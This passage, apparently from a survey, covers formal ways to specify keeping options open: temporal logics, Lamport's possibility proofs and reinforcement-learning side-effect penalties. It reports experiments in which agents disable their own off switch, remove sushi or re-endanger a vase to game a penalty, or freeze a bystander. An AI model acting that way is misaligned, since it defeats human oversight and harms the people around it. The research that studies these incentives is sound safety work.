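The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns to choose actions that bring high rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an agent's objective by which rankings of policies each can express. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

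One of these methods assigns a number to every trajectory (an infinite sequence of states and actions) and ranks policies by the expected value of that number. It covers every objective that LTL can express, because the number can be 1 if the trajectory satisfies the LTL formula and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value is then the probability that the formula holds.

Subramani and colleagues prove that no such averaging can express the objective of making a certain trajectory happen with probability at least 50% while being indifferent to any higher probability. For example, if only two trajectories are possible and the desired one has probability x, the expected value has the form a + bx. Policies with x = 0.5 and x = 0.7 must be equally good, so b must be 0. But then a policy with x = 0.4 has the same expected value, although it misses the 50% threshold.

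For the same reason, maximizing an average cannot ensure that Ann and Bob have equal chances of getting the kidney. An agent that maximizes an average never has a reason to toss a coin, because the coin toss cannot have a higher average than the better of the two allocations.

Subramani and colleagues also prove that objectives based on the whole distribution of trajectories are exactly as expressive as objectives based on several expected rewards. The agent can average each reward separately and combine the averages in any way, for example by checking whether one of them is at least 0.5. The general result may need a reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 400 for 10 states and 4 actions. It also assumes that the agent's choices depend only on the current state. Without that assumption, two policies can have the same expected discounted count of every transition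 and still differ in rewards that depend on the history.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimize in general. They also note that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of trajectory distributions that averages can't express must violate the independence or continuity axiom. Someone who accepts both axioms may therefore see little to gain from these methods.

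Anyone who agrees with Diamond faces a practical problem, because many methods for learning an objective from human judgements assume that the reward depends only on the latest transition. Unless the state records that a fair toss took place, these methods cannot learn a preference for the toss, even from people who all share it.

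## Keeping an outcome possible

A fair toss gives Ann and Bob equal chances. Often people only want an outcome to stay possible, whatever its probability. Someone in the clinic's waiting room may not plan to leave but still want to be able to go home.

"Able to go home" has at least three readings:

- Home is *possible from the start* if some path from the starting state reaches it. In CTL this is EF home.
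- Home is always *possible from the history* if, after any sequence of labels the system can produce, some trace begins with that sequence and goes on to reach home.
- Home is always *possible from the state* if some path reaches home from every state the system can be in. In CTL this is AG EF home.

If home is always possible from the state, it is always possible from the history, because every history belongs to a path that ends in some state. If it is always possible from the history, it is also possible from the start.

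### The three readings in the waiting rooms

Waiting rooms A and B have the same traces, but B also has a trap with the label "waiting", from which nobody can leave.

| Reading | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible from the start | yes | yes |
| Always possible from the history | yes | yes |
| Always possible from the state | yes | no |

Both systems can produce the trace "waiting, home, home, ...", so home is possible from the start. After any number of "waiting" labels, both can produce "home" next, and a person who is home stays there, so home is always possible given the labels so far. But B's trap leads only to itself, so home can't be reached from it, and AG EF home is false of B.

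The swap test classifies possibility from the start and possibility from the history as hyperproperties, because both depend only on which traces exist. A path reaches home exactly when its trace contains "home". Possibility from the state is a branching-time property, because A and B differ on it and bisimilar systems satisfy the same CTL\* formulas.

After three "waiting" labels, the person in B may be in the ordinary waiting state or in the trap. They can get home only from the ordinary state. Somebody who reads the record can't tell which state the person is in, so they can't rule out that the person will get home, even when the person is already in the trap.

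If the trap has its own label, "trapped", home is still possible from the start but not from the history "waiting, trapped". Judging by the history then gives the same result as judging by the state. In general, the results match whenever home is reachable from all the states that fit a history or from none of them.

### Reachability without branching time

It is a common claim that reachability needs branching time. The claim is true of AG EF home but false of EF home. In HyperLTL, possibility from the start is simply

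∃π. F home_π

Coenen and colleagues define the truth of such a formula using only a set of traces. Each quantifier ranges over the traces in that set, so the definition does not use the tree.

The claim probably comes largely from Lamport's 1980 theorem that linear-time logic cannot express possibility, but the theorem doesn't cover formulas that quantify existentially over traces.

The models in the proof also cannot contain a hidden trap. Lamport defines a state as an assignment of true or false to each basic fact, so a trap with the same facts as the waiting room would be the same state. The history therefore always determines the current state, and the set of traces determines whether each of the three readings holds.

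Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, in which at least one trace from every initial state must terminate. They write this in CTL as EF terminates and classify it as a hyperproperty. They note that the nearest linear-time requirement, that every trace terminate, is too strong. In the waiting room, it would require everybody to go home instead of letting them choose.

Engineers who have only linear-time tools can check whether an outcome is possible from the start. Helwer (2024), in *Existential quantifiers over behaviors for temporal properties?*, asked users of TLA+, a specification language based on a linear-time logic of Lamport's, how to check that at least one run reaches a given state. Stephan Merz answered that they could use the checker to try to prove that no run reaches it. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a run that does.

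This trick has practical drawbacks. Wang (2020) asked a similar question in *How Can I Specify a State Can Be Reachable in TLC?*, and Merz explained that the checker stops at the first error, so it has to check reachability separately from other requirements. An automated test also has to treat a successful proof as a failure.

Hillel Wayne, a formal methods consultant, pointed out in the 2024 discussion that the trick does not extend to AG EF properties, such as a shutdown state being reachable from every point. In Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026), he adds that it also fails for systems with several starting states. If the outcome is possible from just one of them, the trick produces its counterexample, even if the outcome is impossible from all the others. So the trick can't check Clarkson and Schneider's requirement, which covers every starting state.

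### Hyperproperties without a HyperLTL formula

Possibility from the history is also a hyperproperty, but it is harder to write in HyperLTL. Its definition picks a trace and a moment, then a second trace that agrees with the first up to that moment. A HyperLTL formula must choose all its traces before it refers to any later moment. This rules out a direct translation, but it doesn't prove that no equivalent HyperLTL formula exists.

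*The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* (2016) describes a logic that allows the direct translation. Its variables stand for points on traces, and the predicate E(x, y) means that x and y are the same moment, possibly on different traces. Possibility from the history becomes

∀x. ∃y. E(x, y) ∧ (same labels up to x and y) ∧ ∃z ≥ y. home(z)

where "same labels up to x and y" abbreviates a longer formula that compares the two traces moment by moment.

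This logic can express some hyperproperties that HyperLTL cannot. Suppose the clinic wants to book a cleaner in advance, for a time when the waiting room will be empty in every run. *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties* (2024) cites a proof that HyperLTL cannot express the requirement that a given fact is false on all traces at some moment after the start. The same moment must work for every trace, and there may be infinitely many, while a HyperLTL formula can compare only as many traces as it has quantifiers. Coenen and colleagues show that HyperQPTL, an extension of HyperLTL, can express everything that the first-order logic can.

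No logic can express every hyperproperty. Formulas are finite strings of symbols, so we could number them in a list. There are too many hyperproperties to number this way, so most of them have no formula in any given logic.

### Lamport's closure method

Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998) returns to the problem of stating possibility in linear-time logic. No single formula means "always possibly P" for every system, but Lamport shows how to write one for any particular system and how to prove it.

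A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. Let Π be the system's specification, a formula true of exactly the behaviours the system permits. A behaviour satisfies the *closure* of Π, written C(Π), if we can continue each of its finite beginnings to a behaviour that satisfies Π.

For example, let Π permit a person to wait any finite number of times, at least once, and then be home for ever. Endless waiting violates Π but satisfies C(Π), because after any finite wait the person can still go home. So C(Π) adds endless waiting to the permitted behaviours, which gives exactly the traces of waiting room A.

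*Always possibly P* then holds of the system if, for every behaviour σ that satisfies Π and every finite beginning ρ of σ, there is a continuation τ such that

- ρ followed by τ satisfies Π, and
- P is true at some point in τ.

The definition uses Π, so the formula differs from system to system. Lamport thus avoids his own 1980 theorem, which rules out only a formula that works for all systems. Using Π also makes the whole set of permitted behaviours part of the formula, much as a hyperproperty does.

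Lamport shows that, to prove always possibly P, it is enough to show that we can continue every finite beginning of a behaviour in C(Π) so that the run stays in C(Π) and makes P true infinitely often.

1. Take any finite beginning ρ of a permitted behaviour and continue it in this way.
2. Cut the run off just after P has become true.
3. The result is a finite beginning of a behaviour in C(Π), so by the definition of closure some continuation of it satisfies Π. P has already become true by then.

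Cutting the run off works only if a finite part of it can establish that P was true. A finite part can always do this when P is a fact about a single state.

Lamport's example has two counters, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step raises or lowers x by 1. If x is 0, a step may instead raise or lower y by 1. The system never stops. It may never reach y = 17, because x could grow for ever while y stays at 0. Even so, y = 17 is always possible, which we can prove as follows.

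1. Choose a set of helpful steps. If x is not 0, the helpful step moves x one closer to 0. If x is 0 and y is not 17, it moves y one closer to 17.
2. Show that these steps reach the goal. From any x and y they take |x| + |17 − y| steps. From x = 3 and y = 15, for example, x needs three steps to reach 0 and y then needs two to reach 17.
3. Show that the system can always switch to helpful steps. It permits each of them, so a rule that it must eventually take only helpful steps, and take them as long as there are any, excludes no finite beginning.

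No helpful steps remain when x is 0 and y is 17, although the original system may not stop. This is harmless because the system can continue in any permitted way once y has reached 17.

The rule in step 3 is a *fairness condition*, which in temporal logic means a rule against neglecting a possible step forever. Lamport calls a specification *machine closed* if its fairness conditions exclude no finite beginning. He also proves that his method is complete in the sense that it can prove every true claim of this kind if we can prove all the true statements we need about individual steps. The helpful steps in the general proof are those that reduce the minimum number of steps still needed to reach P.

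The method distinguishes waiting room A from waiting room B if the behaviours are sequences of full states. In A, a rule that nobody may wait forever ensures that everyone reaches home, and it excludes no finite beginning. In B, any rule that ensures everyone reaches home must exclude the beginning in which the person enters the trap.

For finite systems, a checker can also decide AG EF home directly. It searches backwards from home, marking every state from which home is reachable, and then checks that the system cannot reach an unmarked state. Lamport notes that a finite specification should lead to the same graph of states, and so to the same checking algorithm, whether its author thinks in linear or branching time.

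### Hiding a variable

In the 1998 paper, Lamport remarks that hiding a variable does not affect whether a system satisfies a possibility property, as long as the variable doesn't appear in the property. The trap is a good test of this claim.

Waiting room B has two variables, "place" (waiting or home) and "door" (open or locked). In the trap, the place is "waiting" and the door is locked for good. When both variables are visible, the beginning "waiting with the door open, waiting with the door locked" has no continuation that reaches home, so the system does not satisfy "always possibly home".

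If we hide the door, the behaviours that remain are sequences of places, which are the traces of B. Every finite wait has a continuation that reaches home, so Lamport's definition holds for them. Hiding the door therefore changes the result, even though "home" does not refer to the door.

So the remark is false if we hide the variable first and then apply the definition to what is left. It is true if hiding only removes the door from the record and we still ask whether the person can get home from the full state, including the door. Even on the first reading, if the person can always get home in the full system, they can always get home after hiding.

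Lamport made the remark to explain why he could leave the hiding operator out of his proofs. Those proofs concern full specifications, so the example does not affect them. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2026) defines the same requirement in terms of states. From every state the program can reach, some sequence of its steps must lead to a state where P is true. The two definitions agree when each state in a behaviour includes everything that affects what can happen next.

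Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper, in *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, give a more realistic example of the same problem. A server manages a resource that can be free or locked. When a client sends a request, the server returns a result if the resource is free and a rejection if it is locked. The server must keep returning results. It violates this requirement if it keeps the resource locked for ever, but as long as some step can free the resource, another result is always possible.

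In a faulty version, nothing can free the resource once it is locked, so no result ever follows a lock. This version can also reject requests when the resource is free. If we hide everything except requests, results and rejections, both servers reduce to the same small diagram. In that diagram a result can follow any request, so an engineer who checked only the diagram would approve the faulty server.

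Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper study *relative liveness*, which requires that every finite beginning of a behaviour have an infinite continuation with the desired property. This extends possibility from the history, which concerns single events, to properties of whole traces. They prove that a check on the simplified system is reliable exactly when the simplification is *weakly continuation-closed*, which roughly means that it accurately shows what can happen next. The faulty server's simplification fails this condition because the real server can produce only requests and rejections after a lock, while the diagram still allows results.

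They also prove that deciding relative liveness is PSPACE-complete for finite systems, so possibility from the history can be much harder to check than possibility from the state. A checker that has only the labels may have to keep track of every set of states that fits them, and a system with 20 states has more than a million such sets. The backward search for AG EF home visits each state only once.

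### Removing and adding paths

If we remove the step from "waiting" to "home" in system A, only the endless wait remains, which was already a trace of A. Home is now impossible on all three readings. So possibility from the start and possibility from the history are not subset-closed, and removing paths can also destroy possibility from the state.

Adding paths can do harm too.

| Reading | Can removing paths break it? | Can adding paths break it? |
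|---|---|---|
| Possible from the start | yes | no |
| Always possible from the history | yes | yes, if they lead into a visible trap |
| Always possible from the state | yes | yes, if they lead into any trap |

Adding the trap to A gives B, in which AG EF home is false, and removing the step into the trap makes it true again. So a designer who wants people to always be able to get home can't follow a rule such as "allow more" or "allow less".

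Stepwise refinement does not preserve possibility, as Wayne notes, because each stage may remove behaviours. For example, if a specification permits a door to open at any time, a program that never opens it is a valid refinement.

One remedy is to require the program to be bisimilar to the specification. In a note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport explains why researchers in process algebra, a family of formal methods for interacting processes, usually require this. Their methods typically express what a system must not do, and a system that does nothing meets any such requirement. Bisimilarity rules out that system because the program must allow everything the specification allows.

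One log that contains "home" proves that home is possible from the start, but no finite set of finite logs can prove that home is impossible, because the next run might reach it. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements such as "home is possible from the start" *hyperliveness*, meaning that we can extend any finite set of finite traces to a system that meets the requirement. Possibility from the history is also hyperliveness, but logs cannot prove it, because a longer log might end in a visible trap.

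### Is possibility a requirement at all?

Lamport thinks possibility is hardly ever worth requiring of a system. In his note on the 1998 paper, he argues that people want to know that a system will never produce a wrong answer and will eventually produce some answer, which are both trace properties. He says nobody is interested in knowing that it might produce the right answer.

Lamport's example is a cash machine. A customer wants the machine to give them money whenever they press the right buttons. Requiring only that they be able to withdraw money is too weak, because even somebody without an account could do so if a meteorite hit the machine. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport adds that knowing something might be true of a system is of almost no practical use without knowing how probable it is.

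Lamport does think that checking possibility is useful for testing a model. He came to this view after learning that Bob Kurshan, whom he calls very reasonable, regularly checked possibility with his own software. A model of the cash machine includes a customer, and if that customer can never press a button, the model is wrong. A model in which nothing happens satisfies most requirements about what must not happen, so proving that a model meets them may show very little. For example, if a checker confirms that two processes never use a shared resource at once, Lamport recommends also checking that a process can use it at all.

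In practice he settles for checking that an event is possible at least once. He thinks checking AG EF would be more informative, but that engineers are more likely to do the easier check. Wayne mainly uses possibility in a similar way. If a model checker proves that a worker always leaves the "Retry" state, Wayne wants to know that the worker can enter that state at all.

Someone who values an open option will reply that possibility is what they want from the system. Emerson and Halpern argued that a complete specification may need to assert that alternatives exist. Wayne's favourite example is a man who can't shut down his computer because the system preferences interrupt the shutdown. He wants to be able to shut it down, without requiring that it always shuts down eventually.

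Lamport could treat this case like the cash machine and require that whenever the man gives the command, the computer shuts down. For the waiting room, the rule would be that whenever a person tries the door, they get home. This rule is a trace property, and it rules out a locked door that people can still try.

But the rule also holds in a waiting room where the staff strap people to their chairs, because nobody there ever tries the door. To guarantee that people can get home, we also have to require that from every state, they can reach one where they try the door. The two conditions together imply AG EF home, but the second is itself a possibility condition.

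For the cash machine, Lamport can reasonably treat the second condition as a check on the model. The machine doesn't control its customers' fingers, so a model in which they can't press a button is inaccurate. But if the clinic's staff can strap people down, a model in which people can't try the door may be accurate, and the fault is then in the clinic. Lamport's argument therefore works only where the system can't affect a person's ability to act. Otherwise, possibility is a requirement on the system.

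His point about probability has a similar limit. If chance decides whether a door opens, one opening in a billion years is worth very little, though it is enough to satisfy AG EF home. If the person decides whether to leave, the probability that they will leave does not measure the value of the open door, because someone who will almost certainly stay may still care a great deal about being free to go.

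The meteorite is still a problem for defining freedom as AG EF, because the formula does not distinguish a person's own choices from other people's choices or from accidents. If the model includes an earthquake that could break the lock, AG EF home can be true of a prison. A person who values being able to leave wants a path home that depends only on their own choices, or at least on steps they can count on.

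## Loss of options as a penalty or reward for an agent

A checker that tests AG EF home returns yes or no, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. If the reward covers only the task, the agent has no reason to avoid locking somebody in while it works. Two lines of research have tried to make the reward depend on what remains possible.

### A price for states that become harder to reach

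Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the problem of side effects. An agent that has to cross a room quickly may walk into a vase, because its reward doesn't mention vases. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They therefore set a price instead of a ban. At each step the agent receives

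task reward − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d is the loss of options, and β sets how much that loss counts. Going around the vase costs only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it. The reward for the omelette is large enough to pay for the eggs.

The measure d rests on how easily the agent can reach a state y from a state x:

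R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ is a discount. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can reach for certain in one step has reachability 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state it can never reach has 0. The state it is already in has 1. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all |S| states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

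States that become easier to reach count as 0, so gains can't cancel losses.

Suppose a robot attendant controls all movement in waiting room B. It can leave a patient in the waiting room, take them home, or wheel them into the trap. The baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so the patient is still in the waiting room. If the robot chooses the trap, the losses are:

| State | Reachability from the waiting room | Reachability from the trap | Loss |
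|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting room | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Home | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Trap | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63.

If the robot's model merges the trap with the waiting room because both have the label "waiting", the state after the move is the same as the baseline in the model, so the penalty is 0. Relative reachability, like possibility from the state, therefore requires a model that distinguishes the two states.

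Even with the right states, the measure can penalize losses that don't matter. If the robot takes the patient home, the waiting room and the trap both become unreachable, because nobody comes back from home in this model. The penalty is (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3, the same as for the trap, so losing the chance to be locked in counts as much as losing the chance to go home. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. If all the weight is on home, the penalty is 0.9 for the trap and 0 for going home.

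The penalty also depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. If the model splits home into two rooms and the robot can take the patient straight to either, the penalty for the trap rises to (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/4 = 0.70. The two models are bisimilar, so they satisfy the same branching-time properties even though their penalties differ.

### Choosing the baseline

A badly chosen baseline can give the agent a reason to do harm. Krakovna and colleagues compare three.

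- The *starting state* is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes that other people cause. In one published example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish away first. In a clinic where patients can walk out by themselves, the same baseline would give a robot a reason to stop them from going home.

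The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards its edge, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have fallen and broken. Saving it makes the states with a broken vase slightly harder to reach, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty. It can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

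With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for each action only once, so it gains nothing by undoing a good deed. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues let the actual and baseline states both run on with the agent doing nothing and compare them at every later step, giving later steps less weight. In the robot's waiting room, nothing changes by itself, so the penalty stays at 0.63.

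Doing nothing can be a poor standard for comparison. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline such as following the road, but say such a baseline is hard to define for all tasks. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), which measures how agents restrict each other's movements, compares each agent's action with the move that others would expect of it, but in all the scenarios it studies, that move is to stay put.

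### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Each agent learned over 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They also compared relative reachability with two other measures:

- *Unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state.
- *Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of reward functions and measures how much the agent's best possible score on each has changed.

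Besides the sushi and vase worlds, there is a test environment where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, but a slightly longer route leaves the agent able to move it back. The table shows whether the unwanted behaviour occurred with the relative reachability penalty.

| Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
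|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sushi away | yes | no | no |
| Puts the saved vase back on the belt | no | yes, with discounting | no |
| Pushes the box into the corner | no | no | no |

Without discounting, the agent receives no penalty for saving the vase, because it could still break the vase later. Attainable utility did about as well as relative reachability, but unreachability failed in the box world with every baseline. After either push, the agent is on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact baseline state, so unreachability gives both routes the maximum penalty of 1.

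An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where 1 is the best possible score. So of the three worlds, only the box world shows the penalty preventing serious harm. The other two mainly show the harm that a poorly designed penalty can cause. The experimenters also chose β by how well each agent did on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw, and used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. A designer in a new setting would often lack this help.

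A fourth test gave the agent a way to disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability as defined above led the agent to disable it, probably because an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that is switched off, and the measure doesn't penalize gains in reachability. Penalizing gains as well as losses stopped this, but it also discourages the agent from making improvements that people want.

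Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that would distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. In a room with two vases, without discounting, breaking one puts half of the four possible states out of reach, and breaking both puts three quarters out of reach. But in a room with many vases, an agent that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare the rest. Each broken vase halves the number of states still in reach, so with the stepwise baseline the penalty is 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and about 1/1,000 for the tenth.

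Computing the exact measure requires the reachability of every state from every other, which is about a million pairs for a system with 1,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues say this is impractical beyond gridworlds and propose using a sample of representative states. Even in the gridworlds, the agents used an estimate that treated a state as unreachable until they had seen a route to it, so an agent that had never seen a patient go home would receive no penalty for making that impossible.

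### From lost states to future tasks

A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), turns the penalty into a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In its simplest form, which *Be Considerate* (2021) sets out, the agent gets an extra reward at each step before the end of

β(1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s′),

where s′ is now the state that the agent has just reached. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and V_i(s′) is how well the agent could do on it from there. This gives the designer an obvious place to say which options matter, because a task that nobody would want can have probability zero.

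The review *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that, in deterministic environments, the approach is equivalent to relative reachability. The 2020 paper leaves open how to choose the tasks and how to avoid interference when chance plays a part. Later work has kept much of the original design. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages only the negative changes across several measures of value.

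### Rewards that depend on what the agent could have done

An ordinary reward function gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether such a function can express an instruction like "always be able to return to the start". They call such tasks *modal* because the agent's score depends on what it could have done as well as what it did.

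Skalse and Abate's *modal reward function* R◇(s, a, τ) depends on the state s, the action a and the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, it could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start. An ordinary reward expresses the same task if it ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate compare the whole ranking rather than just the best policy because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy and have to choose among imperfect ones.

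They prove two things:

1. For any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses the modal task. Since τ is fixed, we can simply set R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ).
2. No ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*. They define a modal reward as vacuous if a single ordinary reward gives the same ranking of policies whatever τ is, so this half follows directly from the definition.

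What remains is to show that a given task is not vacuous. Suppose two buildings each have a waiting room, where the robot starts, and a side room. In the first building the robot can get back from the side room, and in the second the door locks behind it. The modal reward is −1 for entering a room with no way back and 0 otherwise. Compare two policies:

- Stay in the waiting room.
- Enter the side room and stay there without trying the door.

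The modal reward ranks the two policies equally in the first building but ranks staying in the waiting room higher in the second. Each policy leads to the same states and actions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward gives that policy the same total in both. An ordinary reward therefore can't rank the two policies equally in one building and unequally in the other.

This limit, unlike the one on fair lotteries, disappears once the environment is known. If the environment is finite, the backward search for AG EF finds the states with no way back, and an ordinary reward can penalize them. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they don't know. They also expect modal instructions to be more robust to errors in a simulator. For example, if the simulator underestimates how often a robot slips, a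 robot that learned to avoid the edge of a platform is safer than one that learned only not to fall.

The same limit affects safeguards for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a protocol that lets providers of software tools attach an advisory "destructive" label to them, and a system called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A fixed label can't indicate whether a tool's effects are reversible in a particular environment. For example, whether a deleted file can be recovered can depend on whether the computer keeps backups.

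### Learning what is possible

Skalse and Abate propose a restricted kind of modal reward that an agent could learn without knowing τ in advance. The designer lists *affordances*, which are side tasks that each have their own reward and discount. The main reward may depend on how well the agent could do on each side task if it tried.

To express "always be able to return to the start", the side task gives 1 for entering the starting state, with a discount close to 1. If V(s′) is the agent's best possible score on it from the next state s′, the main reward could be

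R(s, a, s′) · tanh(V(s′)),

where tanh is a function that turns 0 into 0 and large numbers into almost 1. From a trap V is 0, so the agent earns nothing there. This formula works only if the base reward R is never negative. If every move costs 1, as in the box world, the trap cancels the cost and becomes the most attractive place to be.

The second example tells the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe state. A side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the agent subtracts its best possible score on that task from the main reward. If it could enter an unsafe state only once, the penalty is 1 when that state is one step away and about 0.04 when it is ten steps away.

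To learn such a task, the agent keeps one set of value estimates for the main reward and one for each affordance. It updates the affordance estimates with a method such as Q-learning, which can estimate the best policy for a side task while the agent follows another policy. It then uses these estimates to calculate its main reward. Skalse and Abate expect this to converge in small environments, but they give only a sketch and leave the proof and testing to others. They also worry that the agent may neglect parts of the environment that matter only for the side tasks. For example, a robot that never goes near a side room can't find out whether the room has an exit.

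Relative reachability has this form, with one affordance for each state, when only the agent's actions change the environment. A designer who chooses a few affordances by hand avoids both the huge state space and the problem of irrelevant losses, but has to know which options people care about.

### Whose options the agent protects

In all these methods, the agent's own abilities determine what counts as possible. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects to the future-task approach and to attainable utility for this reason. In the waiting-room example, suppose the trap has a lock and the robot has the key, so the robot can wheel the patient back out but the patient can't leave without it. From the trap, the waiting room now has reachability 0.9 and home has 0.81. Because the robot has lost almost nothing, the penalty falls from 0.63 to (0.1 + 0.09 + 0)/3, or about 0.06,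 and without discounting it is 0.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure the other person's control directly as *empowerment*, the amount of information a person's actions carry about the state a few steps later. A patient's choice between staying and leaving can carry up to one bit if it decides where they end up, but in the trap the choice carries no information, no matter who has the key.

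They simulated an assistant helping a user in a five-by-five grid with boxes and walls, while a bystander pursued their own goals. One assistant tried to maximize the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability, and counted how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

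| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

When the assistant that inferred goals could freeze people, it repeatedly froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not help the user. Compared with doing nothing, this would cause no harm. It counts as a loss here only because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes opens the way.

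Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective raised that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the first assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The simulated people never adapted to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would cause such harm.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another, for example if an agent destroys a vase but makes something else possible. The version that Yang and colleagues use depends on how the person actually behaves. A patient who leaves only 1% of the time has about 0.08 bits of empowerment even with the door open, and one who always stays has none. The original definition takes the maximum over all the ways the patient could behave, so a patient who could leave has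 a full bit even if they never do.

Even with better measures, we would still have to decide whether an agent may accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward. With β = 1, a robot that earns 1 for emptying the waiting room will accept the 0.63 penalty and wheel the patient into the trap if every other way of emptying the room carries a larger penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* instead makes acceptable treatment of the person a constraint, and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within it. Krakovna and colleagues rejected constraints because making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is irreversible. That argument applies to a ban on all irreversible change, but a robot banned only from taking away a person's way home could still break eggs.

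## How the cases sort, and which modelling choices change the answer

The waiting-room door has appeared as a yes-or-no requirement, as a penalty for a robot and as a measure of a patient's control. These versions belong to different classes, and the versions of privacy and fairness are just as mixed. Four questions sort them:

- *One trace:* Can a single trace prove a violation, whatever else the system can do?
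- *Swap:* Does every trace-equivalent system get the same verdict?
- *Removal:* Does the requirement still hold after we remove any of the traces? If it concerns the tree, we remove steps but leave every state at least one. If it concerns chances, we rescale the remaining probabilities.
- *Probabilities:* Does the model have to include them?

The answers below assume the labels used in the earlier examples.

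| Value | Version | One trace | Swap | Removal | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Access control | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Privacy | Explicit secrecy, with every step on record | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Privacy | Observational determinism, with or without a stated exception | no | yes | yes | no |
| Privacy | Noninference | no | yes | no | no |
| Privacy | Generalized noninterference | no | yes | no | no |
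| Privacy | Outputs may depend on the schedule but not on the secret | no | no | yes | no |
| Privacy | BNDC | no | no | no | no |
| Privacy | Probabilistic noninterference | no | no | no | yes |
| Privacy | Differential privacy | no | no | no | yes |
| Fairness | Gap between groups of at most 5 points in each year's record | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fairness | Counterfactual fairness, with background factors on record | no | yes | yes | no |
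| Fairness | Each patient can win the kidney | no | yes | no | no |
| Fairness | Counterfactual fairness, original definition | no | no | no | yes |
| Fairness | Individual fairness | no | no | no | yes |
| Fairness | Group parity | no | no | no | yes |
| Fairness | Equal chances of the kidney | no | no | no | yes |
| Open options | Whoever tries the door gets home | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Open options | Home possible from the start | no | yes | no | no |
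| Open options | Home always possible from the history | no | yes | no | no |
| Open options | Home always possible from the state | no | no | no | no |
| Open options | Penalty for lost options stays below a limit | no | no | no | if moves are random |
| Open options | Empowerment stays above a limit | no | no | no | yes |

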